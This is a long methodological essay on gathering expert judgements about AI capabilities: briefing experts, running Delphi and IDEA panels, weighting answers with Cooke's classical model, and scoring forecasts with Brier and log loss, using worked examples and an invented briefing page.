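Whenever a suitable test exists and the systems are available, an organiser should run the test instead of asking the panel. The result will have a date, so the next survey could also use it as a seed.

The OECD names social interaction and creativity as areas without formal assessments, and CADE adds physical dexterity. In these areas, an expert's judgement may be the best evidence available, and the organiser should publish it as a judgement, with the date the expert gave it.

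Some tests exist but outsiders can't inspect them. Epoch AI complains that AI companies often reveal too little about their biological risk evaluations for anyone else to know exactly what the tests measure. The companies may have a good reason, since someone could misuse the details. A panel can still assess how much to trust such a result, preferably with a member who has run similar evaluations and can say what usually goes wrong.

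Test results also need interpretation before anyone can act on them. If an AI scores 80% on code review, an insurance company still doesn't know whether the remaining 20% are harmless oversights or errors that would expose its customers' data. The senior programmer in the invented example is well placed to judge that once someone shows her the current score, even though her knowledge of AI was at least five months old.

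## Bringing experts up to date before they answer

Somebody could show the senior programmer with the five-month-old answers the current scores in a minute. It is much less certain that her judgements would then change by the right amount, because hardly anyone has tested this. A good experiment would ask experts what AI can do, show a random half of them the latest results, ask everyone again and compare all the answers with a direct test of the AI. The studies that come closest used students, lacked a control group or asked about something other than what AI can do.

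### Written briefings

A dated briefing is a page or two of recent AI results, each with the date it was achieved. It might take staff a day to prepare for each question and each expert ten minutes to read. It has to be short, because Baret and colleagues found that respondents will review only a limited amount of material when the rating task is already long. The OECD gave its four mathematics specialists fuller instructions, but these described the adult skills test rather than recent progress in AI, so they don't show whether such a briefing works.

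Reading alone may not change experts' beliefs much. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), people with a master's-level understanding of machine learning or at least a year in a relevant job rated statements about AI before and after a short reading. None of the readings changed their beliefs significantly. But the readings contained arguments as well as evidence, and some of the statements were about how much priority AI deserves, where an argument is easier to reject than a test score with a date attached.

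Experts can also learn a number from a briefing without using it in their answers. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants stated a probability, saw an AI system's recommendation and stated a new probability. Telling some of them how accurate the system was improved their beliefs about its accuracy, but made no meaningful difference to how they revised their probabilities. The task was far simpler than forecasting AI progress. Still, an organiser who repeats the seed questions after a briefing may learn only that the experts remember it, so it is better to check whether their answers to the main questions have changed.

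Briefings can pass on the writer's opinions too. *Skepticism vs. Convenience* (2026) surveyed physics students before and after a lesson on language models. The share who agreed that the models are more accurate than students fell from 54% to 32%, and agreement with a statement about false confidence rose from 58% to 88%. The two surveys reached different sets of students, which may explain some of the change. Even if the lesson caused all of it, the figures can't show whether the students became better informed or just adopted their teacher's view. An organiser can reduce this risk by asking one AI optimist and one sceptic to check the briefing, and letting each add a result.

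### Baseline values

A baseline value is the current state of the art, printed beside a forecasting question, as in LEAP's surveys. Adding one takes almost no effort once somebody has found the number. The best evidence that it helps comes from AI Digest's survey, where forecasts for FrontierMath made after o3 raised the record were more accurate than those made before, though the news gave those respondents more information than a single number would have.

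A wrong baseline harms forecasts, as the same survey's old revenue figure did. The baseline also has to come from the conditions the question asks about. Someone forecasting ARC-AGI-3 scores in the Standard harness would be badly misled by a 99.9% baseline from the other harness.

Even a correct baseline can cause anchoring, or staying too close to a number one has just seen. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists anchoring among the known limits of expert surveys on AI. An expert who sees only "75%" beside a question about next year may just add a few points. If she sees that the record was 50% in March, 62% in August and 75% in December, she has to decide whether that pace will continue. The earlier records can also mislead her into expecting the same pace when progress is about to level off, but at least they don't suggest that nothing will change.

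### Demonstrations

A live demonstration requires a skilled operator, money to run the system and an hour of everyone's time, but it may persuade people whom arguments don't. In a project described below, the Forecasting Research Institute found that people sceptical of AI risk were seldom persuaded by theory but said they would change their minds if they saw AI show dangerous abilities in the real world. They may be wrong about what would convince them.

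A demonstration can mislead experts if the organiser selects which results to show. A system that completes a task one time in five has an 89% chance of completing it at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.8¹⁰), so an organiser who keeps trying and shows only a success can make it look reliable. Showing only failures can mislead in the same way. To prevent this, the organiser should draw the tasks at random before anyone runs the system, and show every result. If there is no time for that, the organiser should at least state how many attempts came before the one shown.

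### Trying a model on one's own work

Experts may still misjudge what a current model can do after using it on problems they know well. In the best experiment on this, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks in early 2025 on software projects to which they regularly contributed. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

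AI tools have improved since. In a February update, METR (2026), which ran the trial, estimated that AI now reduced task time by 18% for returning developers and by 4% for new recruits. Both confidence intervals include zero, but the true savings could be much larger because the study lost some of the developers and tasks that benefit most from AI. The newer figures do not contradict the earlier finding about developers' self-knowledge, and METR still warns that developers' own estimates can be quite unreliable.

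Knowing about this mistake may make people more careful. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent estimated that AI made them three times as fast. METR's own staff reported a smaller increase in the value of their work than any other group, and METR suspects that they had the earlier trial in mind. An organiser could tell experts about the trial before they begin, although some might then overcorrect and underrate the model.

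In *Beyond Better Ideas* (Chen, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026), student teams wrote short research proposals, some with AI and some without. On a five-point scale, students assigned to use AI rated its helpfulness at 3.25 beforehand and 3.57 afterwards. But their rating of how much it speeds up research fell from 3.53 to 3.21, and their confidence in using it also fell slightly. The group had only 19 people, and not all of them answered both times, so these changes could easily be noise. Still, they are a reason to ask about speed, quality and effort separately.

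All this is a reason to measure results in a trial session rather than ask for impressions afterwards. Each domain expert could bring five recent tasks and write down how many she expects the model to complete. An experienced user then operates the model, so that failures caused by poor instructions aren't mistaken for limits of AI, and a colleague grades the results without knowing who or what produced them. The session takes each expert about half a day. Five tasks are too few for one expert to draw conclusions from, because a model that completes 80% of such tasks in the long run would still fail at least two out of five 26% of the time. With five domain experts the panel has 25 results, and everyone should see all of them.

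### Meetings and the ratings nobody changed

Experts can also brief each other. This is useful in a field where only one or two people may know the system that matters, and it can bring up results the organiser has never heard of. The OECD's *Methodology for assessing AI capabilities using the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC)* reports that in 2021 several experts used the group's mailing list while they were rating the questions, and that they could share materials in a chat during the meeting. In the pilot five years earlier, time was so short that experts often discussed a technique just by mentioning an article about it. The 2021 meeting lasted four hours and involved 11 experts, so it took 44 hours of expert time, not counting preparation.

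Discussion seems to have spread knowledge among the experts. Baret and colleagues report that experts in the OECD's studies shared references to recent results and appreciated doing so. But the new ratings they announced aloud were never recorded in the survey, and the OECD dropped the option to revise ratings in later studies.

The recorded ratings therefore did not change after the exchange. Anything the experts learned from each other appears only in the OECD's written account of the discussions, so readers who look only at the percentages will miss it. If an expert gave a question 25%, then heard about a new system and said she would now give it 75%, the OECD's average would still include the 25%.

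The organiser should set aside the last half hour of the meeting for new ratings and give each expert a form showing her earlier ratings for the questions the panel discussed. For each question, she privately enters a new rating and names the result that changed her mind, or ticks "no change". Without the tick, a blank could mean either that she stands by her rating or that she never looked at it again. The organiser should keep both sets of ratings, since comparing them is one of the few ways to find out whether the meeting did any good.

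Meetings also introduce biases. The OECD's handout showed each expert her ratings beside the group average, which is normal in a Delphi exercise but works less well when some experts know more than others. Suppose ten experts give a task a rating of 25% and an eleventh, who has seen a system do it, gives it 100%. The average is 32%, and the one expert who is right looks like an outlier. It would be better to circulate the AI results that the experts know about before showing them the averages.

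### Disagreement that information does not remove

Some experts will still disagree after seeing the same evidence. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were concerned about it. The institute defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned group were domain experts recommended by staff of the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective altruism movement.

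The sceptics and the concerned participants spent eight weeks reading background material, making forecasts and arguing online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics' median probability of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The discussion contributed little to this modest convergence. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

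Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Both thought AI would probably surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But they disagreed about how long AI would take to get far beyond people in every relevant field, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived.

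The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, they expected the answer to narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between a typical pair by only 1.2 points. Progress in many other AI capabilities hardly mattered to either side's estimate.

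The institute recruited people because they disagreed strongly, so a normal panel would probably converge more. Academic rivals who run a joint study to settle a dispute do somewhat better. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) covers 29 scholars from 13 such projects. By the article's count, about 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated. Only people who had finished a project took part, so the true rate of change is probably lower.

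None of this is a reason to avoid briefing a panel on current results. The institute's participants disagreed about the rest of the century, which a page of test scores could hardly have settled. Whether the experts end up agreeing about risk is therefore a poor test of a briefing. A good briefing should bring their answers about what AI can do today closer together. If their estimates of risk stay far apart, more briefing is unlikely to help, and the report should explain both positions.

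### Briefings written by language models

A language model can draft a briefing in minutes, and organisers already use such models in other parts of the process. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* mentions a version of the Delphi method in which generative AI helps the group reach a consensus, partly to save time and keep experts from dropping out.

A model has a knowledge lag too, because its training data usually stop some months before its release. If the data end in January and an organiser uses the model in December, its picture of AI is 11 months old. If time horizons double every four months, its estimate of them will be too low by a factor of 6.7, so the briefing could be further behind than the experts it is meant to help. Letting the model search the web reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because much of the published research is on models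 well behind the frontier.

There is also some reason not to let a model decide which results deserve attention. Chen and colleagues had both people and GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, grade the students' proposals. The human graders gave proposals written with and without AI the same average score, 3.6 out of 5. GPT-4.1 gave an average of 3.9 to those written with AI and just under 3.8 to the others. The difference is small and comes from one old model, but readers would find it hard to detect a similar bias towards AI in a briefing.

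It is safer for the organiser to collect the sources, with their dates, and have the model draft the page from those alone. A person then checks every number against its source and searches separately for newer results and failures.

### A briefing page for one question

The page below is for the question about junior programmers' tasks. Experts receive it after they answer the seed questions. All the results are invented, and the test scores are the ones used for the seed questions.

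> What is the probability that at least one AI system on general sale on 1 March 2027 would complete as many of the 100 tasks below as the junior programmers who first worked on them?

**Results known on 26 February 2027**

| Test | Best score | Earlier records | Difference from this question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs | 75% (1 December 2026) | 50% (1 March 2026), 62% (1 August) | The code is public, so systems may have seen it in training |
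| Adding features | 45% (1 February 2027) | 20% (1 April 2026), 34% (1 October) | The developer's own figure, which nobody else has checked |
| Reviewing code | 80% (1 November 2026) | 55% (1 January 2026), 66% (1 June) | Three attempts per task; this question allows one |

- **Junior programmers:** at one company, senior programmers accepted 58 of 100 pieces of juniors' work unchanged.
- **A weaker result:** the system that scored 75% on fixing bugs completed only 11 of 30 tasks drawn at random from a company's unpublished code.
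- **Our own trial:** the panel's five domain experts brought 25 tasks, and graders who didn't know the author accepted the AI's work on 12. With so few tasks, the long-run rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%.
- **Not known:** how any system does on code as old as that of two of the five companies.
- **Who prepared this page:** a member of staff chose the sources and a language model wrote the first draft. One optimist and one sceptic from outside the panel checked it. It leaves out the organiser's own estimate.
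- **If you know a newer result:** send it to us with its date by noon on 28 February, and we will forward it to the whole panel before anyone answers.
- **With your answer:** name the result that influenced you most, on this page or elsewhere.

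## Combining answers when only some experts know the latest results

A briefing helps only the experts who read it, and it can't include a result that nobody sent in. Suppose the best AI system can complete 60% of a set of programming tasks, and ten experts estimate that percentage. Seven have old information and answer 20, 20, 25, 25, 30, 30 and 30. The other three have used a system that came out last month and answer 55, 60 and 65.

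| How the organiser combines the answers | Result |
|---|---|
| Median | 30% |
| Mean without the two highest and two lowest answers | 32.5% |
| Mean | 36% |
| Mean, with four times the weight for the informed experts | 47% |
| Mean of the informed experts alone | 60% |

Even if the informed experts had all answered 100%, the median would still be 30%. Dropping extreme answers, a common protection against careless ones, removes two of the three experts who know the new system. The mean, 36%, falls in the gap between the two groups' answers. Giving the informed experts four times the weight still leaves the weighted mean 13 points too low, and they would need about 14 times the weight to raise it to 55%.

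A confidence interval doesn't reveal the problem either. The 95% interval for the mean runs from 24% to 48%, which excludes the true score. With a hundred experts in the same proportions, it would narrow to between 33% and 39%. The interval accounts for chance in who joined the panel, but not for a mistake that most experts in the field share.

The organiser sees only the ten numbers, which could have another explanation. If the true score were 25%, the three high answers might come from enthusiasts who had believed a company's announcement, and the median would be a good estimate. So the organiser has to find out what each expert knows, or help them share it, before combining their answers.

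### Surveys and the Delphi method

The simplest procedure is a one-off survey. Each expert answers the questions alone, and the organiser takes the mean or median with equal weights. This is cheap and works with hundreds of people. But the informed experts can't tell the others about the new system, so the result stays at 30% or 36%.

The Delphi method gives them one. *Scalable Delphi*, a paper on using language models as panellists, sums up its principles as repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction. A typical exercise has four steps:

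1. Each expert answers anonymously and gives reasons.
2. The organiser sends everyone a summary of the group's answers and reasons.
3. Each expert privately keeps or changes her answer.
4. The organiser repeats the second and third steps until the experts agree or the planned rounds are over, then combines the final answers.

The combined answer depends heavily on what feedback the organiser sends. Suppose the organiser sends only the mean, and every expert moves halfway towards it. The answers are now closer together, running from 28% to 50.5% instead of from 20% to 65%, but the mean is still 36%. In total, the informed experts have lost as much accuracy as the others have gained. Now suppose the organiser also sends the experts' reasons, including the name of the new system and its results. If five of the seven uninformed experts check this and change their answers to 60%, while two stay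 at 30%, the mean rises to 54% and the median to 60%.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) shows how much disagreement can remain after three rounds of a survey. The study asked 272 specialists in AI risk to rate 24 risks between September and November 2025, and 214 finished all the rounds. For each risk they knew about, the experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm. The highest level, catastrophic, meant for example more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses within five years. Between rounds, the experts saw histograms of the answers and read each other's reasons. Histograms are better feedback than averages here because they keep a separate cluster of high answers visible. The survey also filled in each expert's earlier answers, which saves time but makes leaving them unchanged the easiest choice.

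On average, the experts gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody takes further measures. The 95% confidence interval, 16.9% to 26.4%, measures uncertainty in the average, not the spread of opinion. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes were, and say that Delphi "exposes rather than resolves" this disagreement. The experts agreed more about who is vulnerable, especially at the top of the scale. Their ratings met the study's test for consensus in 81% of cases where the median was "extremely vulnerable", but in only 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable".

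Some studies use the name "Delphi" more loosely. Clemence, Lopez and Kininmonth (2026), in *AI Skills for Life and Work*, describe a "Delphi study" for the British government that consisted of 22 interviews followed by one survey of the same experts. With only one survey, experts can't revise their ratings after seeing the others' ratings, so it helps to check how many rounds a study had.

### The IDEA protocol

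The IDEA protocol is a modified Delphi exercise with a live discussion. Its name stands for its four steps, which *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes for AI risk:

1. Investigate: each expert studies the material alone and writes down a first estimate with reasons.
2. Discuss: the group looks at the first estimates and talks about the largest disagreements.
3. Estimate: each expert gives a second estimate, which may be the same as the first.
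4. Aggregate: the organiser combines the second estimates mathematically.

The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, and the experts don't have to agree. In the example, someone who doubts the new system's score can ask an informed expert how many attempts it had, which is harder to do through written summaries. The version that Baret and colleagues describe also includes seed questions, and the organiser uses the experts' scores on these to weight their second estimates.

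Experts often give four numbers for each quantity: the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two limits. Letting experts choose their own confidence level is meant to reduce overconfidence, but this method can require many estimates from each expert. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates in two rounds. One model of a ransomware attack had ten risk factors and five levels of AI capability, so each expert had to give 50 sets of estimates, or 200 numbers.

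In a smaller study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) published every expert's answers from before and after discussion. They invited twenty experts to a two-hour online workshop on AI and cybercrime, and seven stayed to the end. The experts considered a criminal group that had already got into a large company's systems and wanted to create malware. Professional forecasters had put the group's chance of success without AI at 25%. The experts estimated its chance with a language model, given the hardest task the model could solve from Cybench, the set of hacking problems that AI Digest's volunteers also forecast.

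Each of the five tasks had taken the fastest human team between seven minutes and five and a half hours. The experts worked in two separate groups, and for each task they had seven and a half minutes to read and make a first estimate, five minutes to discuss it and two and a half to revise it. Murray and colleagues left out two experts who had misread the question. The table shows the other five experts' estimates for the two hardest tasks.

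| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Second-hardest task, first estimates | 55%, 40%, 60% | 35%, 32% |
| Second-hardest task, final estimates | 60%, 55%, 60% | 33%, 33% |
| Hardest task, first estimates | 65%, 70%, 75% | 37%, 38% |
| Hardest task, final estimates | 70%, 70%, 75% | 38%, 38% |

For the easiest task, all the final estimates were between 25.5% and 30%. For the hardest, the average was 72% in Group A and 38% in Group B. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that can solve hard problems would help them a lot. Group B replied that the tasks are isolated puzzles, whereas real malware must handle many connected problems, and that few criminals know how to use a model well.

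Everyone had the same description of the model, so out-of-date knowledge of AI can't easily explain this gap. But the discussion may have widened it. For the second-hardest task, the first estimates were spread fairly evenly from 32% to 60%. One member of Group A began at 40%, closer to Group B than to the rest of Group A, and moved to 55% after talking to the group. If that person had been in Group B, the two clusters might have looked quite different. Ordering the tasks from easiest to hardest may also have influenced the estimates, since some participants felt pushed to raise theirs each time.

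### Cooke's classical model

Cooke's classical model deals with unequal knowledge by weighting experts' answers instead of having the experts discuss them. Experts give a low, middle and high number for each main question, as they do for the seed questions. These three numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values, from lowest to highest.

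Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, give the calibration score as

calibration = P(χ² > 2M × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ))

where M is the number of seed questions, sᵢ is the share of true values that fell in each of her intervals, pᵢ is the expected share (0.05, 0.45, 0.45 or 0.05), and χ² follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. An interval that no true value fell in adds nothing to the sum. The score is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. It rewards experts whose ranges contain the truth as often as they should.

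With ten seeds, the best possible score is 0.83, which an expert gets if the four intervals contain one, four, four and one of the true values, in that order. Suppose an expert with old information gives ranges that contain all ten true values, but middle numbers that are all too low. An organiser who checked only whether the expert's ranges contained the true values would miss this problem, but the calibration score reflects it. The sum is ln(1 / 0.45), or about 0.8. Multiplying it by 20 gives 16, and the calibration score is about 0.001.

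The information score rewards narrow ranges. For one question it is

information = ln(R) + Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / dᵢ)

where R is the width of the whole range of possible answers and dᵢ is the width of each of the expert's four intervals. The analyst averages it over the seed questions. For a percentage, R can be 100. An expert who answers 50, 60 and 70 then scores 1.15, and one who answers 20, 60 and 95 scores 0.10. The formula doesn't look at the true value, so an expert who is confidently wrong can get a high information score.

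An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, with a cut-off:

weight = calibration × information, if calibration is at least α; otherwise 0

The analyst chooses the α that gives the combined panel its best score on the seed questions, then scales the weights to add up to 1. The product rewards people who are both realistic about their uncertainty and specific enough to be useful. TU Delft OpenCourseWare's *Computing the Combined score (2)* gives scores for three experts, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

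| | Calibration | Information | Product | Share of the weight without a cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.001 | 1.19 | 0.001 | 0.5% |
| Expert 2 | 0.608 | 0.18 | 0.109 | 41.9% |
| Expert 3 | 0.327 | 0.46 | 0.150 | 57.6% |

Expert 1 gives by far the narrowest ranges but gets almost no weight, because those ranges matched the true values poorly. Expert 3 gets more weight than Expert 2 despite a lower calibration score.

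These weights can be far more unequal than the four-to-one weighting in the programming example. If all the experts had the same information score, but the informed experts had a calibration score of 0.5 and the others 0.001, each informed expert's weight would be 500 times each other expert's. The weighted mean would be 59.8%, and with a cut-off above 0.001 it would be 60%.

The analyst then combines the experts' whole probability distributions, which is safer than averaging their low and high numbers. If one expert's range is 20 to 30 and another's is 55 to 65, averaging the ends gives 37.5 to 47.5, a range that both experts consider very unlikely to contain the answer. Combining the distributions instead keeps a separate peak for each expert. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, cite a check of the averaging method on 33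 studies. The averaged ranges failed a standard calibration test in 18 of them.

### Does performance weighting work?

Colson and Cooke also used these 33 studies, which analysts carried out between 2006 and 2015, to compare performance weighting with equal weighting. They scored each method by multiplying its calibration and information scores. Performance weighting scored higher in all but one study on the questions used to set the weights, but this is an easy test because the analysts had chosen the weights to fit those answers.

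For a fairer test, they calculated weights from about 80% of the seed questions in each study and tested them on the rest, repeating this for every possible split of that size. Performance weighting did better in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of a result at least this lopsided would be about 0.001.

Performance weighting's advantage came from narrower ranges. It had about twice the information score of equal weighting on the questions held back for testing, but only about three quarters of its calibration score. In an example from Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, equal weighting gave a median of 286 positive samples and a 90% range of 1 to 4,769. Performance weighting gave a median of 230 and a range of 60 to 350. The narrower range is much more useful to a risk manager, provided it contains the true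 value.

The benefit is less clear for an organiser who wants only a best estimate. Hanea and Nane write that equal weights often do well at this. Colson and Cooke cite a study by Eggstaff and colleagues in which the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth in 74% of 75 million predictions. But those predictions are far from independent, because they come from splitting the same 62 studies in different ways.

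Other researchers have found less support for performance weighting. Clemen left out one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Performance weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but no significant difference when they extended the analysis to 40.

Cooke objects that leaving out one question at a time is biased against his method. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and another gives it 20%. The coin lands heads and tails equally often, so the experts deserve equal weight. But if the analyst leaves out one tail, the expert who favours heads gets four times the other's weight, and the combined forecast gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. This is a good reason to prefer larger test sets, although we can't tell from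 it how Clemen's comparison would have come out without the bias. The strongest evidence for Cooke's method also comes from a paper he co-wrote.

Weights based on few seed questions are unstable. Leaving out one question can change an expert's calibration score by a factor of three or more. Hanea and Nane compare two invented experts who answer ten seed questions identically, except that four of the first expert's middle numbers are exactly right. The first expert scores 0.39 and the second 0.83, because the formula counts a true value equal to the middle number as falling below it. Hanea and Nane recommend treating scores above about 0.05 as good and not drawing strong conclusions from the differences between them. They also suggest using at least 15 seed questions, more than most of the 33 studies used.

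The weighting can also reduce a panel to one person. In 12 of the 33 studies, the most commonly used version scored exactly the same as the best single expert, which suggests that this expert had all the weight. One of those panels had 21 members, and its organiser may find it hard to tell 20 of them that their answers didn't count. Baret and colleagues warn that performance weights may alienate experts, and the OECD needed the same people again for later studies. Bad scores are also common. Among 322 experts in older studies, 73% had a calibration score below 0.05.

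Cooke argues that everyone should accept the method before anyone answers. The organiser can explain the rule in the invitation, keep individual scores private and publish the equally weighted result alongside the weighted one. These steps make the weighting easier to accept, but they don't make a weight based on ten questions more reliable.

### When the seeds test recent AI knowledge

Cooke's seed questions are meant to test how well experts judge uncertainty, and Hanea and Nane say they shouldn't be just a memory test. A question about the latest AI record is close to a memory test, since anyone who has read the result can recall it. Weights based on such questions mainly reflect who has recent information. They are useful for estimating what AI can do today, but are little help in identifying who can judge what will happen next.

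The weights can also go out of date within a day. If the organiser asks the seed questions in the morning, briefs the panel at noon and asks the main questions in the afternoon, an expert who scored badly on the seed questions may by then know everything she was missing, and a low weight would penalise her for a gap the briefing has filled. The organiser should use the weights only for answers given before the briefing, and return to equal weights for answers given after it.

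Selecting for recent knowledge may also select enthusiasts, because people who try every new model often expect a lot from AI. Suppose the ten experts also estimate what percentage of software companies will use the new system within a year, and the true answer is 15%. The informed experts say 50, 60 and 70, and the others say 10, 10, 15, 15, 20, 20 and 20. The median is 20%. Giving the informed experts four times the weight improved the first estimate, but here it raises the mean from 29% to 44%, much further from the true answer. Using the informed experts alone gives 60%.

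A conditional question can help the organiser tell whether experts who know the latest results give higher forecasts because of that knowledge or because they are more enthusiastic about AI. The organiser asks everyone, "If the best system can complete 60% of these tasks, what percentage of software companies will use it within a year?" If informed and uninformed experts now give similar answers, their earlier disagreement was probably about what the system can do. If the informed experts' answers are still far higher, their knowledge of the score isn't the reason, and the organiser shouldn't give them extra weight on this question.

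For most AI panels, seed questions are more useful for deciding who needs which information than for calculating weights. Performance weighting makes more sense when the experts can't meet or answer again, the panel has answered at least 15 varied seed questions, and those questions closely resemble the main ones. None of the evidence above comes from panels on AI, where an expert's knowledge can go out of date much faster than in some of the subjects the 33 studies covered, such as tobacco and ice sheets.

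### When to publish two clusters

The answers in the programming example fall into two clear clusters, averaging 26% and 60%. Presenting them as rival schools of thought would be misleading, because one group hasn't seen a result that the other has. The organiser should share the result and ask again. If that is impossible, the organiser can report 60% as the estimate, state that it rests on three people's answers, explain how those three were known to be better informed, and list all ten answers.

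Reporting two estimates is better than reporting one average when experts have the same information and understand the question in the same way, but still split into groups for different reasons. The hardest task in the cybercrime workshop seems to be such a case. The mean of all five final estimates is 58%, but nobody's estimate was between 38% and 70%. A regulator who would act at 50% would act on that mean without knowing that two of the five experts put the chance well below 50%. Reporting estimates of 72% and 38%, with the reason for each, would show the regulator that the decision depends on how well hacking puzzles represent real attacks.

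Before publishing two clusters, the organiser should check whether the split was already present in the first estimates, before the discussion. If the experts worked in separate rooms, the two groups should also hear each other's arguments and answer again. The workshop's groups did not do this, so their split may be smaller than it looks.

The report should state how many experts are in each cluster, but readers shouldn't treat the proportions as probabilities. If three experts disagree with two, that doesn't mean the three have a 60% chance of being right. The three may all have relied on the same source, or the organiser may have happened to invite more people from one side.

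Disagreement among experts often has more than one cause, and some of it remains after everyone has seen the latest result. In the Delphi version of the programming example, two experts stayed at 30% after five others had moved to 60%. The two might not have read the feedback, in which case the organiser should contact them. Or they might suspect that the new system was trained on the tasks and would do much worse on unpublished ones. In that case, the report should give 60% as the main estimate and 30% as a minority view with its reason, and the organiser should try to arrange a test on unpublished tasks.

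## Scoring forecasts and correcting for past error

A test on unpublished tasks would show whether the experts who said 60% or the two who stayed at 30% were closer. Forecasts take longer to check, but the organiser should also score each one when its result comes in. After enough results, the scores may reveal a consistent error, such as always guessing too low. Adjusting the panel's next answers by the size of the usual miss can backfire, because experts have been wrong about AI in both directions. The best-known forecasts of benchmark scores were far too low, but experts have also expected far too much of AI in a biology laboratory and in experienced programmers' work. Raising those forecasts would have made them worse.

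### Scoring a probability

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (p − x)²

where p is the probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible one scores 1, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. The logarithmic score, or log loss, uses only the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

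log loss = −ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

It is also 0 for a perfect forecast and 0.69 for a forecast of 50%, but it has no upper limit.

In the 2022 tournament, AI experts gave an 8.6% chance that AI would reach gold level at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave 2.3%. AI did reach that level by 2025. The last two rows show how both groups would have scored if it hadn't.

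| | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Brier score | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Log loss | 2.45 | 3.77 |
| Brier score if it hadn't happened | 0.007 | 0.0005 |
| Log loss if it hadn't happened | 0.09 | 0.02 |

Both Brier scores are close to the maximum, so the difference between the groups looks small. The log losses differ by 1.32, the natural logarithm of 3.7, because the experts' probability was 3.7 times the superforecasters'. Log loss is the better choice if it matters whether someone said 2% or 0.2%. But a single forecast of 0% for something that then happens gives an infinite loss, which makes the forecaster's average permanently infinite. An organiser who uses log loss should announce a lowest permitted answer, such as 0.1%, in advance.

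One result can't establish which group forecasts better. If both groups gave these same probabilities on many similar questions, the superforecasters would score better on average when fewer than about one in twenty of the events happened, and the experts would when more did. The break-even rate is 5.5% for the Brier score and 4.8% for log loss.

Both scores are "proper", which means forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* illustrates this for the Brier score with an event that has an 80% chance of happening. Someone who says 80% can expect a score of 0.16, while someone who says 60% or 100% can expect a worse score of 0.20.

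The same essay also discusses the score forecasters should expect if their own probabilities are right, which for the Brier score is p(1 − p). This expected score is useless for ranking people, because anyone who answers only 0% or 100% expects a perfect score of 0, but comparing it with the actual score can reveal overconfidence. If we treat each group in the tournament as one forecaster, the experts should have expected an average score of 0.17 on the four AI results but got 0.58, and the superforecasters should have expected 0.08 but got 0.82. The four results are closely related, though, so together they provide little more evidence than a single result would.

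An organiser who checks only calibration may not notice that a forecaster knows nothing beyond the long-run average. *Probability aggregation in time-series* (2014) gives the example of a place where it rains on 45% of days. Someone who says 45% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. That person's Brier score is 0.2475, barely better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. To score much better, a forecaster has to tend to give higher probabilities on days when it rains and lower ones on days when it doesn't.

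### Scoring a range

Many questions about AI have a number as their answer, and experts give a range. For a range that should contain the truth 80% of the time, the interval score is

interval score = width + 10 × distance by which the truth falls outside

and lower is better. The 10 is 2 divided by the 20% chance of a miss, so for a 90% range it would be 20. Take Cybench, the set of hacking problems on which AI reached 82% in 2025. A range of 55% to 70% scores 15 + 10 × 12 = 135. A range of 50% to 90% scores 40, and the empty answer of 0% to 100% scores 100. The narrow range was worse than no answer at all.

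For quantities that grow by multiples, such as revenue or time horizons, it makes sense to take logarithms before scoring. Otherwise, when the answer is four hours, an expert who says one hour is penalized much less than one who says 16, even though both are off by a factor of four.

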